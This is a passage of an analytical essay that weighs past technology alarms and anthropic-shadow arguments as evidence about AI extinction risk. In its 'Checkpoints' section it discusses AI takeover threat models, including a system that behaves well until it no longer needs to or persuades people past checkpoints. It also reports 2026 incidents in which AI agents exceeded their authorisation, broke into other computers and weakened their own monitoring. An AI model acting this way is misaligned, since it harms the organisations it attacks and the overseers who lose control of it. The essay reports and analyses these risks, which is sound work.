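In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, and that the smoke might block out the sun. In December 1983 *Science* published two papers that developed the idea. One, by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, modelled the climate and became known as TTAPS, after their initials. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and absorb sunlight, leaving the ground below dark and cold. They calculated that after a war with several thousand megatons of explosives, daylight might fall to a few per cent of normal and inland temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C.

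In the companion paper, Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and other scientists considered what this would do to living things. Crops would fail, and survivors would face hunger, cold and radiation. If the effects also reached the Southern Hemisphere, the human population might fall to prehistoric levels, and "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of extinction.

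The crude TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans to supply warmth. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model that included all three. They found much milder cooling and judged the most apocalyptic outcomes vanishingly unlikely, although they still expected serious damage. Sagan's reputation suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do so. The fires only partly tested the nuclear winter theory, because a burning city can produce a much stronger updraught than a burning oil well.

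More recent models have made the danger look worse again. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. In the simulation, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C, and the cold lasted for years because the sun heated the soot and it rose above the rain that would otherwise have washed it out. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could starve after such a war between the United States and Russia.

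Scientists still disagree about the soot. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to affect the climate for long. Robock's group disputes the Los Alamos assumptions about how much fuel the fires would have. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reported large uncertainties at each stage, from the fires to the food supply.

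Even Xia's estimate leaves about 3 billion people alive. Current models therefore support warnings of mass death, and perhaps of the collapse of civilisation, much more strongly than warnings of extinction. All these warnings remain untested because no one has fought a nuclear war since both sides acquired large arsenals.

The nuclear winter warning may have helped prevent a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the models had been a strong incentive for him to act, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But leaders had many other reasons to avoid nuclear war and reduce their arsenals. Counting nuclear winter as an averted harm would require evidence that the war would otherwise have happened and that the climate would have reacted as predicted.

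### Mirror life

The most recent of these alarms also comes from biologists. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images of each other like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. As far as anyone knows, none has ever existed in nature, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA.

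In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build such a bacterium, and supported the warning with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, and Church, who had witnessed the recombinant DNA dispute firsthand.

The 38 scientists feared that mirror bacteria would escape the controls that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes that break down normal proteins would not fit mirror ones. A mirror bacterium inside a person's body might therefore multiply with little resistance. Outside the body, viruses that infect bacteria could not use its machinery to reproduce, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections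 in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. The technical report answers that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that certain ordinary bacteria can live on them. It is uncertain how well a mirror bacterium would grow on these nutrients in soil or in a human body. The objection that worked against Cavalieri is also weaker here, because although mirror bacteria would still have to compete for food, viruses and predators would attack their ordinary competitors and leave them alone.

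The warning describes a threat to people, crops and wild species at the same time, and identifies nothing that would reliably stop it. It is not quite an extinction claim, because it does not go as far as everyone dying, but it comes closer to one than anything in the 1974 letter.

Scientists responded with further meetings, including ones at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Few people defended building a whole mirror organism, but there was more disagreement about which earlier steps to allow. Mirror proteins could make long-lasting medicines because the body is slow to break them down, and the 38 scientists wanted that research to continue. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such medicines much easier to produce but also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

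The 2024 paper estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and nobody has built one. Restraint disrupts less research now than it did in 1974, when experiments were under way and Berg's colleagues had to interrupt their work. But if restraint lasts, nobody will find out by experience whether the warning was right.

### Counting the failures

The table lists these four alarms along with the two that physicists settled. "Open" means a warning is untested and experts still treat the danger as a serious possibility.

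| Alarm | Who raised it | Mechanism | Were the conditions met? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | Edward Teller | An atomic bomb starts a reaction that spreads through the air | Yes, from 1945 | False alarm |
| Particle colliders, from 1999 | Walter Wagner, Otto Rössler and others | A strangelet or black hole consumes the Earth | Yes | False alarm, on evidence from theory and the stars |
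| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg and colleagues; Cavalieri in stronger terms | Altered bacteria spread cancer, toxins or drug resistance | Largely, as the rules were relaxed | Mostly a false alarm; borderline as an extinction claim |
| Grey goo, 1986 | Drexler, later Joy | Self-copying machines consume the biosphere | No | Untested warning; Drexler now thinks an accident unlikely |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Sagan, Ehrlich and colleagues | Soot blocks sunlight and crops fail | No | Open, though later models make extinction look less likely |
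| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Bacteria that immune systems and predators cannot control infect many species | No | Open |

An extinction alarm is false only if its conditions were met and extinction did not follow. That happened in three of the six cases, so the record is three failures out of three, not six out of six. The conditions of the other three alarms have not been met, so those alarms don't count as evidence either way.

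If the list includes only warnings that everyone might die, recombinant DNA drops out, and on a strict reading so does mirror life. That leaves four cases, two false alarms and two untested. On the longer list, a reader who thinks the early precautions on recombinant DNA prevented an epidemic would count that case as averted harm instead of a false alarm, which would leave two false alarms among the three tested cases.

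All of these scores come from very few cases. If one in five alarms of this kind were correct, three chosen at random would still all be false about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Three false alarms in a row therefore can't show whether such alarms are always wrong or are right a fifth of the time.

The sample is also not random. It consists of famous, well-documented cases, most of which began with scientists who could explain what they feared. Adding Ralph Nader's warning about a pound of plutonium would raise the number of failures, and J.B.S. Haldane's fear of atomic energy would be another warning that is still partly untested. Nobody knows how many other alarms scientists raised and settled in private. The one involving Teller and Bethe might have stayed unknown too if historians had taken less interest in the atomic bomb.

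The choice of coding rule also determines how the AI warning is counted. Under the rule that produces six failures out of six, the warning has already failed, because AI exists and humanity has survived. But most people who give the warning mean systems more capable than today's, so under the stricter rule it is untested.

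## Why survival says less about extinction claims

If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere in 1945, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who counts past extinction alarms will therefore find that none came true, however dangerous the world has been. People do survive to record social-harm alarms that prove right, such as the one over New York's electric wires.

Survivors can also repair a harmful technology or give it up, which nobody can do after an extinction. A clean record may therefore be weaker evidence of safety when the claimed harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to observe the harm or correct the mistake.

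### What survivors can observe

Imagine 2,000 planets whose inhabitants have all invented the same powerful machine. On half of the planets the machine is harmless. On the other half it has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and it does so on 900 of them. That leaves 1,000 safe planets and 100 lucky ones. Historians on all 1,100 can truthfully write that no invention has ever wiped out their species, whether their planet was safe or lucky. If the machine had only ruined people's health, all 2,000 planets would still have historians, and 900 of them would have a disaster to describe.

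Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone alive to observe them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not prove that planet-destroying catastrophes are extremely rare. Even if a catastrophe typically sterilised each region of space every 10,000 years, anyone who asked how often this happened would be living in a place that had escaped so far.

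They looked instead for evidence that did not depend on our own survival. If black holes or strangelets often destroyed planets, they could have destroyed Mars or Jupiter without harming anyone on Earth. But every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars about twice as old.

Vacuum decay would leave no such ruins. In this speculative disaster, empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived. To estimate how often it might happen, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before destruction reached them. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, reduced the later numbers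 to allow for destruction, and calculated what share of observers would live on planets that formed as late as ours. If catastrophes came every 1.1 billion years on average, the share would be about one in 1,000. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. They derived their revised limit on collider risk from the same calculation.

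A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that Earth's birth date is informative only if catastrophes prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy finished ones. Hostile robots colonising space, one of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom list, would be unlikely to wait for aeons at a place where a planet might form. The objection is sound for most dangers, but vacuum decay would prevent planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the date mainly for that case. In any case, their bound covers only catastrophes whose frequency does not depend on human activity. They explicitly exclude nuclear annihilation and extinction by engineered microbes or nanotechnology.

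*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title as a term for the part of history that no observer could find in their own past. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth within the last million years, because nobody would be here if one had.

To show how survivors can underestimate a deadly risk, Ćirković and colleagues imagined a huge volcanic eruption with a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, which humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have no eruption in that time, and 50 of the other 500 would survive one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who use the past as a guide will tend to put the chance at one in 11 instead of one in two, too low by a factor of 5.5. The error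 is larger for deadlier events. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

An online essay, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, uses this argument against people who cite failed predictions of doom. We are around to check a doomsday preacher's prediction only if it was wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". If that is right, the failure of past extinction alarms provides no evidence about whether new ones are right.

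### The case against the anthropic shadow

The example of the 2,000 planets also contains the answer to this argument. Before anyone switched on the machine, an inhabitant who didn't know which kind of planet she lived on should have given even odds that it was safe. Afterwards, 1,000 of the 1,100 surviving planets are safe, so if she is still alive, the odds are ten to one that hers is safe. Her survival tells her a good deal about her planet, even though she could never have observed any other outcome.

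Thomas (2024) defends this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence. He imagines Sarah, who fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish. Normally her catch is no evidence about small fish, because they would have slipped through. But if she knows the net was designed to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. In the same way, the fact that humanity has lasted long enough to examine its past is evidence that fatal disasters are rare.

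Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5 comes from leaving out this part of the evidence. Their 1,000 planets all have the same 50 per cent chance of an eruption, but people trying to estimate that chance don't already know it. If we add 1,000 calmer planets where the chance is only 10 per cent, 900 of them have no eruption, and 10 of the other 100 survive one.

A survivor who finds no eruption in her planet's past must then be on one of 900 calm planets or 500 violent ones. If she finds one, she is on one of 10 calm planets or 50 violent ones, so the odds are five to one that hers is violent. An astronomer watching from a safe distance would also see the dead planets but would get the same odds in both cases, because eruptions hit 100 calm planets and 500 violent ones. Survivors' histories contain too few eruptions, but survivors are also more likely to live on calm planets,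 and the two effects cancel out. So survivors can use the frequency they observe without correcting it.

The remaining question is whether the astronomer and the survivor are in the same position. Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where the Earth's volcanoes can't hurt her. Jill could have found the Earth dead, whereas Jack would not have been alive to see it. But both know the Earth's whole history, and their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no way for that difference to be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so if Jill can conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack can too.

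Surviving can teach us about a risk, though someone could still argue that it can't because we should treat our own existence as certain from the start. Toby Crisford, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests this objection with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either gun. Having survived gives the player a reason to keep the same gun. Players who keep it survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both only about once in 1,000 times, because they are sure to face the dangerous gun once.

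The dispute is not completely settled. Thomas admits that his case depends on choices that philosophers dispute, chiefly about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Someone who does this while imagining that she doesn't yet know who she is or when she lives may be led to the Doomsday Argument, which says that humanity will probably end fairly soon, since otherwise we would be living improbably early in its history. Thomas (2021) argues against it in *Doomsday and objective chance*. Crisford finds that the anthropic shadow needs equally special assumptions. It requires that there are a great many inhabited planets and that we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history as we are, which is hard even to define for aliens.

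The critics have the stronger argument, and the essay on failed apocalypses goes too far. But survival is evidence only about dangers that people have actually lived through, and even then it can be weak. People would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten years with a technology that had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, so ten years of survival barely distinguishes it from a harmless one. For the fears about the atmosphere and the colliders, physics provided much better evidence than survival did. Most AI warnings are still untested, so people have not yet lived through the dangers they describe.

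Even if Thomas is right about everything, extinction claims are harder to judge from the record for another reason. Some alarms about social harm proved justified and others did not, so people can compare the two groups to learn what justified alarms tend to look like. For instance, they could check whether warnings from insiders come true more often. Nobody can make that comparison for extinction alarms, because nobody would survive to study one that came true.

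### Near misses and natural extinction

An anthropic shadow, if real, would hide only disasters that leave no witnesses. Even the nuclear war that Lili Xia and her colleagues modelled would leave billions of people alive. The absence of such a war is therefore ordinary evidence about how likely one is, though it is little evidence of how deadly one would be.

Ćirković and colleagues make a related point about past disasters. If people find several disasters of one type in their history, they can infer that this type seldom causes extinction, because a deadlier type would probably have wiped them out. They learn nothing about how deadly a type is if they find no examples of it.

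Near misses are informative too. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* remarks that scientists know of few, if any, natural events that almost killed everyone. The best-known candidate is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković and colleagues say may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) are more doubtful, noting that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption and that most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse then.

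Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's age to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider a risk that high almost impossible. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they think the true risk is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the one-in-87,000 limit to one in 870,000.

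Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether an observation selection effect could have misled them. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any scientists will find a long history behind them, whatever the extinction risk. But if the risk were very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, and their histories would be short. In the simplest model, allowing for the selection effect raises the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The distortion becomes severe only if science always takes a long and nearly fixed time to appear. The researchers find that implausible, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. On Thomas's view, even the small correction is unnecessary.

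Other species provide an independent check because our existence doesn't depend on their survival in the same way. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even the highest typical rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, is well below their upper limit for humans.

These limits don't apply to AI. They cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, and nearly all of those 200,000 years passed without any modern technology.

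If anything, a low natural risk makes human inventions look worse by comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. Even if only one such war in 1,000 killed everyone, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-1,000 figure are both guesses, but the example shows how easily one new danger could exceed all the natural ones combined.

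### Trial and error

People have learned to live with many technologies by making mistakes with them. John Quiggin's advice about the millennium bug, "fix on failure", was a deliberate version of this method. It can be the cheapest policy, but only if someone is still able to make repairs after the failure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which he defined as risks that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People developed their habits and institutions for handling danger through long experience of wild animals, poisonous food, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl. All of these left survivors who could learn from them. With an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors."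 People would have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it before experience had shown it was real.

If he is right, the failed alarms about social harm are less reassuring than they look. Railways killed passengers and electric wires killed linemen, and those deaths gave the survivors a reason and an opportunity to make the technology safer. So the record reflects how well people corrected their mistakes as well as how dangerous the inventions were to begin with. Anyone who applies the record to AI assumes that people will be able to correct their mistakes with AI too.

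Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Because survivors could observe such a takeover, the anthropic shadow would not arise, and the absence of one so far is ordinary evidence about how likely one is. But the survivors could not reverse it, so the problem of correction is as serious as it is for extinction.

However, his argument applies to the final mistake, and people may be able to learn from smaller ones before it. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb learned about lithium-7 from a test that went badly wrong without ending the world. How much people can learn this way depends on the danger. They can study small asteroid impacts to prepare for large ones, but burning the atmosphere has no useful small version, because the reaction either spreads or dies out.

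### Checkpoints

Some AI researchers think AI is more like the asteroids, because a dangerous system would have to pass through stages that people could see. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They consider human extinction from AI conceivable but very unlikely. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the environment, and that AI cannot yet do any of these on its own.

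AI would have to manage without us before it could compete with us for resources. People mine the metals, ship the parts, build the power stations and chip factories, and lay the cables. The researchers say that until machines do all of this, a superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it needs people and try to preserve them. It would need control of weapons of mass destruction to hunt us. It would need far more energy to alter the climate, and "data centers do not build themselves". The researchers call these stages checkpoints, at which people can notice that the danger is growing and intervene. They conclude that we will know in advance if extinction by AI is becoming a more credible concern, so it need not be a global priority now.

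This is a better argument than a list of old panics because it gives people things to watch for, such as whether governments are building autonomous weapons of mass destruction or whether an industry still needs its workers. If the argument is right, trial and error can still work for AI, because the early errors would be survivable.

But people would have to act at the checkpoints as well as notice them. Full automation would probably arrive through thousands of separate purchases, each saving somebody money, and none would obviously be the one that made people dispensable. An AI system might also get past a checkpoint by persuading people to do things for it. Richards and colleagues recommend countering this with public education and protective software, like those used against phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Anti-phishing measures are worthwhile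 if they reduce the number of victims, but a defence against losing control for good might have to work every time.

A capable system could also behave well until it no longer needed to. The machine I.J. Good imagined, whose operators were well paid, would give nobody a reason to intervene before it was too late.

Events in 2026 provided a partial test. In several incidents, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond what their operators had authorised. Some broke into other organisations' computers, and some weakened the monitoring meant to keep them in check. These were small losses of control. Developers and outside investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done and published accounts of it.

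The incidents support the claim that people can notice danger before a catastrophe, because AI has produced visible failures well short of one. The feared ignition of the atmosphere could not have given such warnings. But the published cases include only those that somebody noticed, which is another selection effect. They would omit any agent that successfully hid its actions. A series of small failures also doesn't show that a large one would leave time to respond.

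Whether people will heed the incidents is still uncertain. Engineers' warnings about *Challenger* did not stop the launch. None of the 2026 incidents ended in catastrophe, so a sceptic can count them among the alarms that came to nothing, while someone who fears AI can call them near misses. Investigations followed the incidents, but more capable agents did too. Developers or governments would show more clearly that they were heeding the warnings if they said in advance what kind of incident would make them stop, and then stopped when one occurred.

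## Whether the same habits of fear produce both kinds of alarm

A defender of the argument from past panics can admit that bicycles and AI threaten very different things and still have a good reply. On this view, people were wrong about bicycles because of the way they came to be afraid. If people came to fear AI in the same way, their fear deserves no more trust, whatever harm they have in mind. Written out, the reply is:

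1. Alarms about new technology mostly come from habits and incentives that work in much the same way whether or not the technology is dangerous.
2. If people would have raised an alarm whether or not there was a danger, the alarm is little evidence of danger.
3. The alarm about AI comes from the same habits and incentives.
4. So the alarm about AI is little evidence that AI is dangerous, whether people fear for their jobs or for the species.

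This reply addresses how often such alarms are wrong, which is the point that matters, and gives a reason to expect the same error rate when the stakes are higher. But it gives no reason to think that AI is safe. If a dog barks at everyone who comes to the door, its barking doesn't change the chance that a visitor is a burglar. Someone who accepts all three premises should therefore ignore the alarm and examine the technology.

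Premise 2 is hard to dispute. The other two depend on what the habits and incentives are.

### Four possible causes

The simplest candidate for a shared habit is a bias towards seeing threats. An animal that flees from a harmless rustle loses a few seconds, while one that ignores a snake may die, so people might be expected to frighten easily. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, offered a small piece of evidence, writing that people can't tell Plato's complaints about the young from modern ones unless someone names the source. If adults say the same thing about every generation, their complaints don't depend on how the young behave. Alarms about technology have been less uniform. New Yorkers' fear of electric wires peaked after a series of deadly accidents, so it responded to the danger.

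News organisations also profit from fear. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes the sociologist Jock Young, who wrote in 1971 that the commercial media had an "institutionalized need to create moral panics". Other businesses can profit too, and Garland mentions record producers who tried to start a panic about the drug ecstasy to get free publicity from the outrage. *Social media and moral panics* argues that digital platforms have, on balance, made people more inclined to panic.

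Coverage does not always have much effect, however. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues contrast the eighteenth-century outcry over gin, which led to eight acts of Parliament, with recent headlines about "Booze Britain", which led to no new laws. They also describe research in which newspaper readers' views of asylum seekers resembled those of their papers, but point out that people may choose papers they already agree with. Media incentives also do more to explain how a warning spreads than why someone first gave it. Edward Teller was working on a secret wartime project when he wondered whether a bomb might ignite the air, so newspapers neither prompted his concern nor reported it.

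Tyler Austin Harper attributed the extinction fears of the 1920s to elite anxiety. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Doomerism as reactionary elitism* endorses this explanation and adds that similar anxieties fed fascism then and are feeding it again now, but it offers little evidence that the anxiety caused the fears. According to Garland, the criminologist Paul Rock found the same weakness in much research on moral panics, which often fails to show that the supposed background anxieties existed, let alone that they produced the panic.

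The Cold War provides some evidence against the theory. In *The Rise and Fall of Nuclearism* (1992), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues that Americans' surges of nuclear fear were genuine responses to what they saw as Soviet challenges, and that elites who tried to orchestrate a panic typically failed or made things worse for themselves. He also argues that the genuine panics gave politicians the support they needed to build many more nuclear weapons, so fear may have increased the danger.

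Elite anxiety doesn't easily explain the alarm about AI, because many of the loudest warnings come from people whose wealth and standing AI has raised. These people may fear losing what they have gained, but a theory that fits both people who are gaining status and people who are losing it rules out little.

Other critics blame a long tradition of apocalyptic prophecy, and they point out that talk of superhuman machines often comes with hopes of immortality. Their evidence is mostly resemblance, which can mislead. Teller's fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere resembles Judgement Day, but he got the idea from nuclear physics. Blaming the apocalyptic tradition also creates a difficulty for the reply that the same habits of fear produce both kinds of alarm, because people didn't need that tradition to worry about bicycle face or comic books. If the tradition distorts people's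 judgement, it does so mainly about the end of the world. The difference in claimed harm would then matter, because extinction claims would be less reliable than social-harm claims.

### Ungar's distinction

Much of the research on such causes grew out of a 1972 book by the sociologist Stanley Cohen (not the gene-splicing pioneer of the same name). He studied the British reaction to seaside disturbances involving two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In a moral panic, as he used the term, people come to see a group or condition as a threat to society's values and blame "folk devils", outsiders who seem to embody what has gone wrong.

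In 2001 Ungar argued that people's alarm about nuclear, chemical and environmental hazards is different in kind. He drew on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's theory of the "risk society", which *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (Mythen, 2005) summarises. Beck thought that wealth protects only some people, but dangers such as nuclear accidents threaten everyone. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) sets out Ungar's contrast under four headings, which the table below paraphrases.

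| | Moral panic | Alarm about a modern hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Falls on a powerless group | Passes back and forth between companies, agencies and governments |
| Origin | Powerful people define the problem | Campaigners and ordinary people raise it |
| Claims | Experts and officials describe a familiar moral threat | Rival groups argue over science that nobody can settle |
| Exaggeration | Researchers can compare the fear with the facts | The harm lies in the future, so there are no facts to compare |

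If Ungar is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because research on the mods and rockers can't explain how people came to fear AI. The AI alarm fits his second column quite well, since the people blamed run some of the world's richest companies and the feared harm lies in the future. It fits less well on origin, because scientists and company founders did much to start the alarm.

But Ungar does not divide alarms where the objection about scale does. *Botched Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana*, a study of media coverage, describes his contrast as one between threatened values and "irreversible potential catastrophes". The second category covers more than extinction, since a chemical leak can do irreversible damage to one valley without harming the rest of the world. Most fears of pollution and reactor accidents are about social harm, and Ungar puts them in the same category as a fear of extinction.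 His distinction therefore separates the alarm about AI from the panic over comic books, but not from the fear of nuclear power.

Cavanagh tested the distinction between moral panic and risk on British newspaper stories about the Internet from 1995 to 2000, and found features of both in the same alarm. The stories had an obvious folk devil, the paedophile lurking in chatrooms. But The Observer also blamed people in the Internet business, and The Telegraph blamed foreign governments that let child pornography circulate. Journalists raised the alarm first, the police and ministers took it up, and pressure groups joined in later. The stories mixed moral outrage with statistics and technical explanations, and many were about what the Internet would soon do to people. Cavanagh concluded that moral panic and risk are two ways of presenting people's anxieties, and that researchers can't treat them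 as separate.

Sean Hier argued in 2003 that the two kinds of alarm were merging as people attached moral blame to risks. His earlier paper, *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (2002), supports premise 1 more directly. It argues that a panic takes hold when campaigners' claims match people's feelings and their "common sense", and does not depend on an objective assessment of the harm. If this is true of claims about teenagers, it may also be true of claims about reactors or AI. But Hier's argument is theoretical, and it doesn't show that the claims that catch on are false, because a true claim can catch on for bad reasons.

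Garland agrees that Ungar's distinction "can be overdrawn". He observes that alarms about hazards typically begin with threats to health and life, and often end with criticism of the way people live. Moral panics may not need folk devils. David and colleagues report that Swedish newspapers covered benefit fraud in intense bursts but mostly avoided stories about individual cheats. Ungar himself had applied the term "moral panic" to nuclear fears in his 1992 book, and *The Missile Gap*, a 2015 Virginia Tech dissertation, did the same.

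Ungar's point about exaggeration is the most relevant to AI, and it is half right. Nobody can compare the fear of an AI takeover with the number of takeovers, but people can compare a fear with the evidence available at the time. Ralph Nader's claim about a pound of plutonium was about the future, yet physicists could still show that his estimate was far too high. If Ungar were completely right, nobody could call the AI alarm either exaggerated or proportionate.

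Ordinary moral panics are also hard to measure. Garland gives the example of London in February 2007, where gunmen had killed several people, some of them teenagers. The Conservative politician Alan Duncan said that Britain needed to be "recivilized", and complained about its binge drinking, asthma and poor language skills. Whether this looks like exaggeration depends on the period measured. The New York Times pointed out that murders and gun crime were falling, but Garland adds in a note that the murder rate had fallen only in the past year, and had risen over the previous two decades.

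The label "moral panic" also depends on who applies it. Garland says that sociologists seldom use it for fears they share. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics refused to use it for the American reaction, even though they thought it fitted in most respects. About six years later, other writers were using it freely. So a critic who starts by calling the AI alarm a panic has assumed part of what they need to prove.

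Ungar's critics have shown that his two kinds of alarm overlap, but not that the same causes produce both, which premise 3 requires.

### Coffee, tobacco and leaded petrol

In a 2024 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attacked a cruder version of the panic argument. He was responding to a social media thread whose argument, by his account, was that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has also compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee.

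In Alexander's parody, someone once wrongly denied that halibut were a kind of fish, so AI must also be a kind of fish. One failed warning shows that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew. He adds that coffee is a poor example of a failed warning, because kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did contribute to both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

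He then considers a more charitable reading, that coffee is mentioned to remind people of many other needless panics and so of a general bias towards alarm. He replies that one can just as easily propose a bias towards ignoring dangers that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. His examples include tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm before people worried about them enough.

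People were slow to act on warnings about smoking and leaded petrol. By 1950 medical researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, but cigarette companies disputed the link for decades. In the 1920s some workers who made the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning, and public health experts warned about the exhaust fumes, yet leaded petrol for cars remained on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. Habits and incentives explain this complacency at least as well as they explain any panic. Smokers enjoyed smoking, the additive made engines run better, and companies made money from both.

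Sociologists have also studied complacency. Cohen later wrote a book about denial, which Garland treats as the opposite of moral panic. People in denial may say that nothing happened, that what happened was not what it seemed, or that it was justified. Garland notes that researchers have terms for overreaction and underreaction, but none for a proportionate reaction.

Alexander thinks that anyone who appeals to the bias towards alarm must first show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He thinks nobody has shown this, and perhaps nobody could. This seriously challenges premise 1 but doesn't refute it, because people may overrate dangers that are vivid and unfamiliar, and underrate those that are slow, familiar or profitable. AI is both unfamiliar and very profitable, so people could be making either mistake about it, or different people could be making different ones.

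Alexander had warned against this style of argument before, in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The post says attempts to dismiss people as biased are usually unproductive because everyone is biased all the time. For instance, a liberal could discount his own conservative arguments because he is a well-off, straight white man.

Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligent machines are impossible, but later he couldn't see why it was any better than the argument about coffee. One mistaken denial shows only that such denials can be wrong,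 and people who called perpetual motion machines impossible were right. J.B.S. Haldane's mistaken reassurance about atomic energy has the same limits as evidence.

How much an example shows depends on how it was chosen. Alexander imagines being told that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a war has a hundred important aspects, each side is bound to be better at some of them. A supporter of Russia who went looking for a Russian advantage would have found one whichever side was going to win, so the tanks are almost no evidence. An aspect picked at random that favoured Russia would be slight evidence. How much the examples of coffee and Rutherford show also depends on how they were chosen.

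This criticism defeats any argument that relies on a single example. It is weaker against the argument from habits and incentives, which uses examples only to illustrate a theory about where alarms come from, though that theory needs its own evidence.

### How an alarm behaves

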